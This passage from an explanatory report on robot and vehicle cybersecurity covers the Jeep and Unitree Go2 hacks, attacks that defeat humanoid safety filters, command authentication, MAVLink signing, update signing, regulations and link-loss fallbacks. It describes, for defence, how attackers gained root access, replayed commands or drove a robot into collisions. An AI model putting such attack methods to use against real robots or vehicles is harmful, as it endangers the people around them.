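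The Jeep had two CAN buses, one for the steering, brakes, engine and transmission, and another mainly for comforts such as heated seats. The radio was connected to both, with no gateway between it and the steering. But taking over the radio's main processor did not give Valasek and Miller access to either bus, because a second chip inside the radio handled the CAN messages. They had to replace that chip's software to make it send their messages.

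After that, they could use the car's own driver aids. For a car to park itself or use adaptive cruise control, its steering or brakes must accept commands over the network. Valasek and Miller had already used such features to control steering in earlier work on a Ford and a Toyota, while physically connected to the cars. In the Jeep they also used diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics, to stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the wheels.

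Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove the Jeep on a highway while the two researchers attacked it from miles away. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they cut the transmission and later shut down the brakes, and that the car ended up in a ditch. According to Greenberg, quoted in Fortune (2015), they could control the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission, though at that time they could turn the wheel only when the car was in reverse. They had shown that a distant attacker could cause a crash, but not that one could drive the car along a road.

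### The carrier's block and the recall

Sprint blocked the port on its own network, so owners did not have to do anything. FCA US, which made the Jeep, claimed in its account to the regulator that this removed "the risk of any long-range, remote hacking". But a copy of the recall notice, *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, states that the block might not have reached every vehicle and did not address other ways into the vehicles.

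FCA US decided on the recall on 23 July 2015, and it eventually covered about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners could install the new software from a USB stick or go to a dealer. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, shows that 38% of the vehicles had been repaired by late October 2015 and 80% by the following July. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives a figure of 98.6% after two years. That is a very good rate for a recall, but without Sprint's block, almost 880,000 vehicles would still have had the open port in late October 2015.

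FCA US knew of no criminal attack that used the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, judged that the safety systems in the company's cars "mitigate, but do not completely prevent" such attacks.

### Unauthenticated messages in the Unitree Go2

An attacker on the network of Unitree's four-legged Go2 faced fewer obstacles. The programs inside a Go2 exchange messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industrial standard that many robots use. Laflamme (2026) reports in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that one of these programs accepted DDS messages without authentication. Laflamme, who later found the UniBLEed flaws, and another researcher, Ruikai, found the problem two days after their robot arrived, although they started from tools that other Unitree enthusiasts had built.

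The program runs small routines that owners assemble from ready-made blocks in Unitree's phone app. It ran them with root access, so anyone on the network who could send it a message could also run their own code as root. By the time the researchers reported this in October 2025, a newer software version had blocked those messages on the consumer model. The researchers then found a second way to get their code into the program, by altering the blocks that the phone app stores. In both demonstrations, the code started when somebody pressed a combination of buttons on the robot's hand-held controller, and it stayed available for later use. Both gave the researchers root access but not control of the legs.

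Unitree replied to the researchers within a day and reproduced both attacks in November. Around the same time, someone passed on the confidential report, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Unitree released a fix for the phone app flaw months later, in February 2026. Laflamme believes the posting was an honest mistake. He expects the unauthenticated messages to remain in the EDU version, which Unitree sells to customers who want to program the robot's movements themselves.

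### What ROS 2 security adds and costs

Many developers build robots with ROS 2, free software that connects a robot's programs to one another, usually through a messaging standard called DDS. With ROS 2's default settings, any program that joins the network can read every message and send commands.

ROS 2's optional security extensions give each program, or group of programs, a certificate that proves its identity. A signed file lists which topics the program may read or post to, so a camera program could post pictures but not commands that move a leg. The extensions can also encrypt messages or add a code that reveals tampering. Developers have to choose the strict setting, because under the permissive setting a program without a certificate can still start and communicate without protection.

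The cost in speed depends mostly on the size of the messages. Suppose that a robot's processor can encrypt or decrypt 1 gigabyte a second. A joint command of 200 bytes then takes 0.2 microseconds at each end, plus a small fixed cost for handling the message, which hardly matters even at 1,000 commands a second. An uncompressed high-definition picture of 6.2 megabytes takes 6.2 milliseconds at each end:

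2 × (6.2 MB ÷ 1,000 MB per second) = 12.4 ms

At 30 pictures a second, a new picture arrives every 33 milliseconds, and encryption would use more than a third of that time. Developers can avoid most of this delay by fully protecting movement commands and leaving pictures unencrypted inside the robot, since security settings can differ by topic.

The work of managing certificates and permissions is harder to avoid. If each robot in the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 ran 30 programs with separate identities, the operator would have to issue 300,000 certificates and replace them before they expired. It would also have to keep the permission files up to date, because one missing line can block a message the robot needs. Sharing one certificate across the fleet would save nearly all that work, but would bring back the weakness behind UniPwn, in which a secret taken from one robot worked on all of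 them.

Authentication of this kind would have kept strangers from sending messages to the Go2. It would probably not have stopped the attack through the phone app, because the robot is supposed to accept messages from the app. An intruder with root access to a computer can also use any certificate stored on it.

### Safety filters in humanoid robots

Checking who sent a command also doesn't help if an authorised user sends a harmful one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, studied how such a user could make a humanoid hit something despite its safety filter. A safety filter is a program that checks movements chosen by other software before they reach the motors. If a movement would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the most similar movement that satisfies its safety rule.

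A basic filter measures danger as

φ = d_min − d

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. If φ is positive, the robot is too close. The filter then looks for the command nearest to the original one that makes φ fall at a set speed, called the escape rate.

Choosing the escape rate is difficult, as a simplified braking example shows. Suppose that an arm moves towards a post at 1 metre per second and the filter reacts when 5 centimetres remain. To stop in time, the arm must slow down by at least

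1² ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 10 metres per second, every second

Suppose the arm hits the post if the filter requires less than 10, and in its current posture the arm can manage no more than 12. If the filter requires 15, no possible command meets the requirement and the filter fails. Only settings between 10 and 12 work, and that range changes with the arm's speed and posture. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their simulations, where raising the escape rate first defeated the attack, but raising it further made the attack work again.

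The attacker in their study is an ordinary user with no special access. In a hospital, a visitor might ask a robot delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water on the way. Either errand alone would be safe. But the extra errand leaves the robot's arm at a speed or in a posture from which the filter cannot prevent a collision when the robot resumes the delivery. To plan this, the attacker has to know the filter and its settings, where the obstacles are, and the robot's existing task. Bao and colleagues argue that someone could learn the settings by buying the same model of robot and reverse-engineering its software. They also assume that the robot accepts new errands in the middle of a task.

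The researchers tested seven filters in simulation with a single obstacle and found an attack that worked against each. They then repeated one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, which moved only its upper body near a fixed obstacle, and report that all seven filters failed again. In the case they describe in detail, the robot's arm struck the obstacle.

They also wrote a program, SIREN, that searches for harmful errands. It tried 125 for each simulated scenario, which took about an hour, and 65.5% of them caused a failure, compared with 35.2% of errands chosen at random. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as random choice, but these figures give 1.86 times. The text also mentions 35 scenarios, but the results table has 40. Neither mistake affects the finding that every filter could fail.

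Bao and colleagues used only scenarios in which they already knew an attack existed, so the percentages do not measure how often real robots are vulnerable. They say they cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. A failure could also mean that the robot got stuck, which is less serious than a collision. If the units in their table of single-obstacle tests are correct, the arm passed within 3 millimetres of the obstacle even without an attack, a margin that few operators would accept around people.

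One suggested defence is for robots to refuse new errands once they have scheduled a task. This would stop the hospital visitor, but perhaps not an intruder in the operator's servers, who could schedule both errands from the start. An emergency stop also carries a risk, because a humanoid that freezes mid-movement may fall on someone.

### Tesla's claim about its driving controls

Carmakers say they learned to separate the radio from the steering. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Senator Andy Kim asked whether attackers had ever gained control of a Tesla. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, replied that the controls for accelerating, braking and steering are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), an unofficial transcript. Seven weeks later, in a letter published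 by Senator Ed Markey's office (2026), Tesla said its staff can in rare cases drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, because someone who steers a car from an office has reached its driving controls from outside. Both could still be true if Moravy meant something narrower.

He may have meant that no outside message goes straight to the steering, and that a remote driver's commands go to the car's driving software, which decides whether to carry them out. The letter supports this reading, because it says that staff can take control only if the driving system grants access, and that the car checks the connection and its own condition before it accepts commands. The driving software would then be a gateway that limits what commands sent over the control channel can do, but the channel would still exist.

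Moravy may instead have used "outside" to mean people without permission, which would fit Kim's question about cyberattacks. But the protection would then consist of logins and encryption, and an intruder with a stolen login and security device might get past it.

Another possibility is that Moravy was describing the cars Tesla sells, and that only its robotaxis allow remote driving. This is less convincing, because the hearing was about autonomous vehicles and he began his answer by mentioning the fear that someone might take one over.

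The first of these readings fits Tesla's letter best. That reading leaves open whether an intruder could change the software that grants access, and Tesla does not say in the letter whether separate hardware enforces the speed limit. Tesla can change its driving software remotely. In his written statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) describes over-the-air updates that continuously improve the software, and he told Kim that two people must approve new firmware with separate keys. His claim that nobody can reach the controls from outside is not in the written statement, so he may have worded a spoken answer too broadly.

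Moravy also told Kim that nobody had ever been able to take control of a Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* gives two counterexamples. In 2016, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles (19 km) away. In 2017, Jason Hughes found flaws in Tesla's central server that let him send commands to any of its cars. From his home in North Carolina, he moved a car in California with Summon, a feature that lets owners call their car out of a parking space.

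Tesla fixed the server overnight and the brake flaw within ten days, and Electrek knows of no criminal who has taken control of a Tesla. Moravy's answer would be defensible if he had limited it to criminals. Hughes tested one car, with help from Tesla's head of software security, but he did control its movement remotely. He didn't have to break into the steering, because Summon was a command the car was built to carry out. A gateway that blocked every direct steering message would still have let it through.

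## Checking that a command is genuine and permitted

Jason Hughes sent a Summon command through Tesla's own server. To reject a command like that, a robot has to check the action commanded as well as the sender.

### Six checks on every command

Suppose that each command to a robot in the invented delivery fleet contains an instruction, the robot's serial number, a running number called the counter, an expiry time and the name of the program that sent it. The sender signs all of this together. The robot's computer then makes six checks, in this order:

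1. **Signature:** it matches the message and the sender's key.
2. **Recipient:** the serial number is the robot's own.
3. **Counter:** the number is higher than in the last command accepted from this sender.
4. **Expiry:** the command is still in date.
5. **Permission:** this sender may give this kind of command to this robot.
6. **Limits:** the movement stays within fixed bounds, such as a top speed and a permitted area.

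If any check fails, the robot discards the command and reports the failure. The robot checks the signature first because an attacker could have written anything in a message whose signature hasn't been verified. It also must not store a new counter until the signature has passed. Otherwise a forger could send one message with an enormous counter, and the robot would then reject every genuine command as old.

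The counter and the expiry time protect against different attacks. An attacker can jam the robot while recording a command, so that the robot never receives it. If the attacker sends the recording an hour later, its counter is still new to the robot, and only the expiry time stops the command. The expiry time works only if the robot's clock is right, and a robot that sets its clock by GPS may get the wrong time from forged signals.

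### A forgery, a replay and an order from a captured server

The last command Robot 417 accepted from the dispatch server was number 8,250. The robot's permission list allows that server to choose destinations within one district, but not to steer. The robot's limits include a top speed of 5 metres per second, or 1.5 metres per second on a crowded pavement.

Suppose a stranger with a transmitter sends the robot a message ordering it to a canal path. The message has the right serial number, a plausible counter and an expiry time that has not passed. However, the stranger does not have the dispatch server's key and has to make up a signature, so the message fails the first check, which tests the signature.

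The stranger then sends a recording of command number 8,113, yesterday's genuine command to unlock the lid. The signature is valid and the serial number is correct, but the robot rejects the message because 8,113 is lower than 8,250.

An intruder who has taken control of the dispatch server sends the third message, a command to drive the robot at full speed through a crowd outside a railway station. The server signs the message with the real key and adds the next counter value, so only the last two checks can stop it.

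| Check | Forgery | Replay | Order from captured server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Recipient | Not reached | Passes | Passes |
| Counter | Not reached | Fails | Passes |
| Expiry | Not reached | Not reached | Passes |
| Permission | Not reached | Not reached | Fails, because this server may not steer |
| Limits | Not reached | Not reached | Would fail on speed, even if the server could steer |

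An intruder who knows the permissions can send orders that stay within them. For example, an order to go to the station at walking pace passes all six checks if the station is in the right district, even if 300 robots receive the same order. To detect such mass orders, the operator could require a second server to count orders and countersign them before the robots accept them, so that an intruder would have to take control of both servers.

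The captured server must also not be able to change permissions or limits. If the dispatch server can rewrite the permission list, an intruder there can add steering to the list. The operator should therefore sign the list with a different key and keep that key elsewhere. An intruder with root access to the robot can delete all six checks, so the most important limits belong in a safety controller.

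Security also depends on which program signs the orders. In the warehouse arrangement that VDA describes, a broker forwards orders from fleet control to the robots. If a robot authenticates only its connection to the broker, anyone who takes over the broker can write orders. If fleet control signs each order itself, that attacker can delay or block orders but cannot forge them.

### A separate key in each robot

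A sender can sign a message in two ways. With a shared key, the sender and the robot hold the same secret, and either can produce a valid signature. With a key pair, the sender signs with a private key and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so a thief who takes the robot apart finds no key that can sign commands to the rest of the fleet.

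In mutual authentication, the robot and the server each prove their identity before exchanging anything else. The server sends a random number, and the robot signs it with its private key. The server checks the signature using the public key in the robot's certificate, a signed statement that links that key to a serial number. The robot then checks the server in the same way. Because the numbers are new each time, an attacker can't pass either check by replaying a recording of an earlier exchange.

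The safest place for the robot's private key is a security chip that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder with root access could still use the chip to sign messages, but only while they controlled that robot. Giving each robot its own key would have removed the shared secret that UniPwn exploited, but it did not prevent UniBLEed, because Unitree's servers decrypted any robot's key for any customer.

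Keys need managing for as long as the robot is in service. In the factory, each chip generates its own key pair, and the maker issues a certificate for the public key. When an operator buys the robot, the operator issues its own certificate. Someone who can tamper with the factory's records could enrol a fake robot at this stage.

Certificates expire, so the robot has to replace its key from time to time. It generates a new key pair and uses the old key to sign its request for a new certificate. The servers should accept both keys for a short period, in case the reply containing the certificate gets lost.

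If somebody steals a robot, the operator can revoke its certificate, and the servers will refuse its next connection. A stolen server key is harder to deal with, because the operator has to notify every robot and some may have no reception. Server certificates that last only a day solve most of this problem, since the stolen key stops working the next day even on robots that missed the notice.

Giving all 10,000 robots one-day certificates would mean about seven renewals a minute, and a robot parked without reception for a weekend would return with an expired certificate. Certificates that last 90 days need about 111 renewals a day. The longer period is reasonable for the robots because the servers can refuse a stolen certificate immediately.

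### Message signing in MAVLink 2

MAVLink is the message format used by ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots for drones. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the first version of MAVLink has no authentication, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. The second version offers optional message signing.

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the algorithm. The drone and the ground station share a 32-byte secret key. The sender puts the key in front of the message and runs both through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint. It keeps the first 48 bits:

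signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + contents + checksum + link number + timestamp)

The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The timestamp counts 10-microsecond units since the start of 2015. It must rise with every message on a given link, so it also serves as the counter. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is lower than the previous one from the same sender on that link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own.

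A 48-bit signature is short but still impractical to guess. It has about 281 trillion possible values, so an attacker who tried 1,000 random signatures a second would need about 8,900 years on average. The short signature also saves radio capacity. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message, which at 20 messages a second uses 11% of a link that carries 19,200 bits a second, the slowest rate in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*. Sending all 256 bits of the signature would raise that to about a third.

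MAVLink signing covers the signature, the counter and, roughly, the expiry time, but it does not provide a permission list. A program that needs the key to read a drone's battery level can therefore also use it to sign an order to land.

The shared key is the main weakness. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* says that all devices in a network must share one key. MAVLink describes a narrower limit, in which its standard C and Python libraries allow one key per link but the protocol permits more. An operator could therefore give each drone its own key, with some extra work. If the drones all share a key, anyone who gets it from one drone can command the others. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* says that the autopilot stores the key on a removable memory card, where anyone holding the card can read it.

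Signing is also off by default in PX4, and enabling it has no effect until the owner installs a key. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* says MAVLink systems typically run on implicit trust, but does not report how many operators use signing.

Even when message signing is turned on, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. These messages may come from equipment that cannot sign them. A drone that automatically avoids other aircraft might swerve in response to a forged warning, although PX4's documentation does not describe such an attack.

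PX4's protection against replayed commands also has a gap. PX4 saves its latest timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by disconnecting the battery. When the drone restarts, its stored timestamp is therefore usually from the day its owner installed the key, and it might accept commands recorded since then. Following MAVLink's general rules would close most of this gap, because they recommend saving the timestamp at least once a minute and correcting it when GPS supplies the time.

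Two versions of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* give different rules for changing a key. In one, the drone accepts a new key only through a USB cable. The other allows the change over any link if the drone is not ready to fly and the request is signed with the current key. Under the second rule, someone who stole the key could replace it remotely and lock the owner out.

Signing leaves the messages readable, so an eavesdropper can still follow where the drone is going.

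### Signed updates, two approvals and staged release

An over-the-air update can replace the program that makes the six checks, so it needs stronger protection than an ordinary command. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature before installing the update. A well-designed robot also checks its software every time it starts, using a public key fixed in its hardware. These checks prevent an intruder who takes over the download server or the radio link from installing altered software.

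The robot also needs to check the update's version number and reject any version older than the one installed. An old version still has a genuine signature, so an attacker could send it to bring back a flaw that the maker has since fixed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations' cybersecurity rules for road vehicles, lists this attack. It also lists altering the software before the maker signs it and stealing the signing key, neither of which a signature can stop.

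Requiring two people to approve each update makes both of these harder. Tesla told the Senate that it works this way, with separate keys. Suppose that each of two employees has a 1% chance of losing control of their key in a year, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that both lose control is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If both keys are on the same office network, a single break-in could expose them both, and the risk moves back towards 1%. The second approval also adds little if the person giving it never examines the update. The robots should check both signatures themselves, because if a server checks the approvals and then signs with one key, an intruder in that server can sign an update without them.

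Staged release limits the damage from a bad update that gets past the checks. The operator of the example fleet might send it to 10 robots on the first day, then to 100, 1,000 and finally all 10,000, a day apart. If the update makes the brakes fail immediately, staff can stop the release after 10 robots. But a malicious update that behaves normally for a week would pass every stage and then affect the whole fleet.

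Staging also delays urgent repairs, since 9,000 of the robots would wait three days for a fix. An operator under attack may have to choose between installing an update it has barely tested and leaving robots with a flaw that somebody is already exploiting.

If the release server alone decides which robots get an update, an intruder on that server can send it to all of them at once. To prevent this, the people who approve the update can also sign a list of serial numbers for each stage of the rollout, and a robot can refuse the update if its number is not on the list.

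### Private cellular networks and network separation

In a private cellular network, a company runs its own masts and issues its own SIM cards for a site such as a port or a warehouse. Its robots' traffic doesn't have to cross the public internet or share a network with the public's phones. A private network would help against an attack like the one on the Jeep, where anyone with access to Sprint's network could reach the car's open port.

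It does not stop jamming or attacks from a captured server or robot, which is already inside the network. A thief might also join the network by putting a stolen robot's SIM card in a laptop, so each device should still have to prove its identity to the servers with its own key.

An operator with delivery robots in ten cities has to use public phone masts, but it can pay the phone company for a private route that connects the robots' SIM cards only to its own servers. Strangers on the internet then cannot contact the robots directly, though the operator has to trust the phone company's staff and equipment.

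Network separation divides the operator's computers into groups and allows only listed connections between the groups. The operator can keep office laptops on one network, the dispatch server on another and the update-signing computer on a third. An attacker who infects an office laptop through an email attachment then has no direct route to the robots. Depot Wi-Fi can also block robots from contacting each other, which stops a worm from spreading over Wi-Fi but not over Bluetooth.

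The permitted connections remain open, however. Dispatch has to reach the robots, so an intruder in the dispatch server can reach them too.

A design that doesn't accept a message just because it came from a trusted network is usually called "zero trust". A robot designed this way makes the same six checks whether an order comes from the internet or the next room. For the three messages to robot 417, this protects better than a private network, which would probably have kept out the stranger but not the intruder in the dispatch server.

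### What the rules require, and from when

The table covers two binding regulations for vehicles, three sets of standards, and a European law on connected products. The dates for the vehicle regulations are in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the VCA, Britain's vehicle approval authority, and in INCIBE's *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles*.

| Rule or standard | Covers | Main requirement | Date |
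|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | A security management system and protection against listed threats | New models July 2022; all new vehicles July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | The same | A system for managing software updates | The same |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Security engineering throughout a vehicle's life; voluntary | Published 2021 |
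| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Security for products, sites and suppliers; voluntary | Published in parts over many years |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | A cybersecurity risk assessment, as part of safety | Published February 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold in the EU | Secure design, updates and reporting | Reporting 11 September 2026; main duties 11 December 2027 |

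### The vehicle regulations

Regulation 155 comes closest to requiring the first of the six checks. It states that "The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives." Manufacturers must also protect stored keys, use secure update procedures and limit staff to the access they need.

The regulation lists the same check of authenticity and integrity as the countermeasure to replay attacks. This check is not enough without a counter or something similar, but the regulation allows for one because it requires another suitable measure where a listed one is inadequate.

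UNECE's treatment of captured servers is also incomplete. It lists servers as a possible means of attacking a vehicle, including by dishonest staff, but the countermeasures it pairs with that threat all protect the server, and none specifically requires the vehicle to refuse a harmful order that the server has signed. The manufacturer only has to consider ways to detect false messages on a car's internal network.

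Approval depends largely on audits, in which officials examine the manufacturer's management system and interview staff. They must also test a sample vehicle. The manufacturer's certificate lasts up to three years. At least once a year, the company must report attacks to the approval authority and confirm that its protections still work. The regulation does not require anyone to publish these reports.

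Porsche stopped selling its petrol-engined 718 Boxster and Cayman in some countries, which is the best-known sign that the regulation has an effect. *Cybersecurity Management System for UNECE Regulation 155*, by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security, says the models did not meet the requirements. This shows that the rule can keep cars off the market, but not that approved cars are harder to attack. The two carmakers with the default administrator password provide no evidence either way, because Curry and Shah did not name them and nobody can check whether they held certificates.

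According to Automotive World, the United States does not apply Regulation 155, so the regulation does not bind robotaxis on American roads. The publication still expects the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to influence American practice. Regulation 155 does not require compliance with that standard and mentions it only as an example of what an approval authority's assessors should know.

NewTec, a German consultancy, describes Regulation 156 as the companion rule on software updates, which requires manufacturers to set up and run an update management system. A company with a thorough system can still approve a malicious update if someone alters the code before it enters the system.

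### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the new edition covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects safety. The theft of floor plans, for instance, would probably fall outside it.

An engineer writing in ELE Times says that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and cites IEC TS 63074, which in turn relies on IEC 62443. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on complying with IEC 62443 itself. That series includes detailed guidance on separating networks by dividing a site into zones and controlling the connections between them.

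ISO 10218 may help more with the last of the six checks. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. A speed limit or protective stop in separate hardware still works when an attacker controls the server sending the commands. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, also lists new clauses on remote control and on a single point of control, meaning only one control station can command the robot at a time.

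This standard would cover few of the robots in the published attacks. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products, flying robots, police robots and service robots in places open to the public. Whether it covers a humanoid in a factory is less clear. Akshay Chalana, a reader who commented on The Robot Report's article, argues that the new edition could cover a humanoid's arms but not the hazards of its walking.

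American standards bodies adopted the new edition as R15.06-2025 in September 2025, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). Compliance usually depends on customers and insurers asking for it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will cover many of the machines that the other rules leave out, including robot vacuums, talking toys and most humanoids. It excludes cars approved under EU vehicle law, certified aviation products and equipment made only for defence. Most small drones do not need aviation certification, so the Act probably applies to them.

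From December 2027, manufacturers selling in the EU must protect "commands, programs and configuration" against unauthorised changes, control access, and supply security updates, which should normally install automatically. They may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. Unitree could not lawfully put new G1 robots on the EU market if they still had the buffer overflow.

The Act also treats a manufacturer's servers as part of the product if the product needs them for one of its functions. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart home device remotely. This matters because DJI's servers lacked the ownership check, so a rule covering only the vacuum would not have addressed the flaw.

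The Act may still not cover companies that build robots for their own use. It applies to products that a company supplies on the market, and an operator that keeps its robots and sells only deliveries could argue that it supplies none.

Reporting duties are already in force, and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

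Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the takeover of a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident. A flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited does not trigger the duty to report. Laflamme's demonstration of UniBLEed on robots he was allowed to test would therefore not, by itself, have required Unitree to report the flaw.

The reporting duty also covers products already on sale. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the rest of the Act generally does not apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Many robots with weak authentication could therefore stay in use legally for years.

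Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. National authorities will decide how strictly to enforce the rules. It is too early to judge whether the Act makes robots safer, but the incident reports it requires should eventually provide better evidence of how often criminals attack robots than researchers' demonstrations can.

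## What robots do when the link fails

The six checks protect a robot only against messages that arrive. If a jammer, a tunnel or a crashed server cuts the link, the robot has to stop or operate on its own. Its designers have to choose in advance which it will do, and engineers call this behaviour the fallback. A poor choice can leave the robot blocking a road.

### How a robot decides that its link is lost

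To detect a lost link, the robot and the server exchange a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The robot restarts a timer each time it receives one. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost and begins its fallback. Signal strength is a poor guide to whether the link is working, because a modem can have excellent reception from a phone mast while the operator's server is down.

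The heartbeat needs authentication too. Otherwise an attacker could block the operator's commands and send false heartbeats, and the robot would carry on as if its operator could still reach it.

The server has its own timer, which is often slower. In MQTT, a common messaging protocol, the broker treats a silent robot as disconnected after one and a half times the agreed interval. If that interval is 10 seconds, a robot may have been standing still for most of 15 seconds before the operator's screen shows a problem. Neither timer shows why the messages stopped, and from the robot's side, jamming looks much like signal loss in a tunnel.

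Choosing the timeout involves a trade-off. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with a 2-second timeout travels

1.5 × 2 = 3 metres

before it reacts. If it then brakes at 1.5 metres per second, every second, it needs another 0.75 metres to stop. A shorter timeout reduces the first distance but makes the robot stop for brief interruptions that would have ended by themselves.

Suppose that a robot's link drops out 60 times an hour, for half a second on average, and that long gaps are rarer than short ones in the way an exponential distribution describes. The share of gaps longer than a timeout of T seconds is then e^(−T/0.5), which gives:

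| Timeout | Distance before reacting | Needless stops per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.75 m | 22 an hour |
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 8 an hour |
| 2 seconds | 3 m | About 1 an hour |
| 4 seconds | 6 m | 1 every 50 hours |

In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, a 2-second timeout would cause about 11,000 needless stops an hour, and a 4-second timeout about 200. Real links probably have more long gaps than in this example, because a robot behind a large building may lose reception for a minute.

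The right timeout also depends on how much the robot relies on the messages that have stopped. A robot that a distant person is steering needs a very short timeout, because nobody is in control once the link fails. A robot that plans its own path and avoids obstacles can safely wait much longer. By default, for example, the drone autopilot PX4 allows half a second without a signal from a pilot's hand-held controller and 10 seconds without one from a ground station.

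### Five fallbacks compared

| Fallback | Where it suits | What the robot needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Slow robots indoors or on a pavement | Working brakes | It may block a road or an exit |
| Pull over | Cars and trucks | Sensors, driving software and a free space | There may be no space nearby |
| Finish the task | Warehouse vehicles, survey drones | A stored route and full control on board | The operator cannot cancel the task |
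| Return to base | Drones, some delivery robots | Its own position and enough battery | The way back may no longer be clear |
| Land | Drones with little battery or no position | Clear ground below | People, traffic or water below |

Robots often combine several responses to a lost link. A drone may hover for a few seconds in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land early if its battery runs low. A warehouse robot that follows VDA's standard finishes the released part of its route, then waits.

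Stopping in place requires the least from the robot, so it is usually the last resort when other fallbacks fail. It is also the fallback most likely to cause trouble in traffic. Returning home is vulnerable to jamming because most drones find their way back by GPS, and someone who jams the control link may jam GPS too.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m.

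Reports usually say that at least 100 cars stopped. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes this figure to a traffic officer in a video by the news outlet The Paper. An article on the Chinese portal ifeng (2026) gives 80 to 100, and Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, gives about 200. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000. No published account gives the number on the road that evening, so it is unclear whether the fault hit every working car or only some.

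Many robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's elevated ring roads, which carry fast traffic and have no traffic lights. The doors opened, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane, with vehicles passing on both sides. Other vehicles hit some of the taxis from behind, but police reported no injuries.

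One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his app showed the trip as still in progress and that customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 (2026) adds that the car drove itself to the hard shoulder at around 10 p.m., and that police and an Apollo Go employee reached him about an hour later. According to the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026), another passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out.

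Lu's car later reached the hard shoulder, which suggests that its sensors and driving software were still working, though someone at the company may have helped it remotely. Either way, the car had not used the safer fallback of pulling over when it first stopped. Tech Brew notes that robotaxis are generally designed to pull over when something goes wrong, and that nobody has explained why these did not.

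### Two explanations and no official finding

The police called the cause a "system failure" in their preliminary statement, which could mean almost anything. Two more specific explanations have circulated since.

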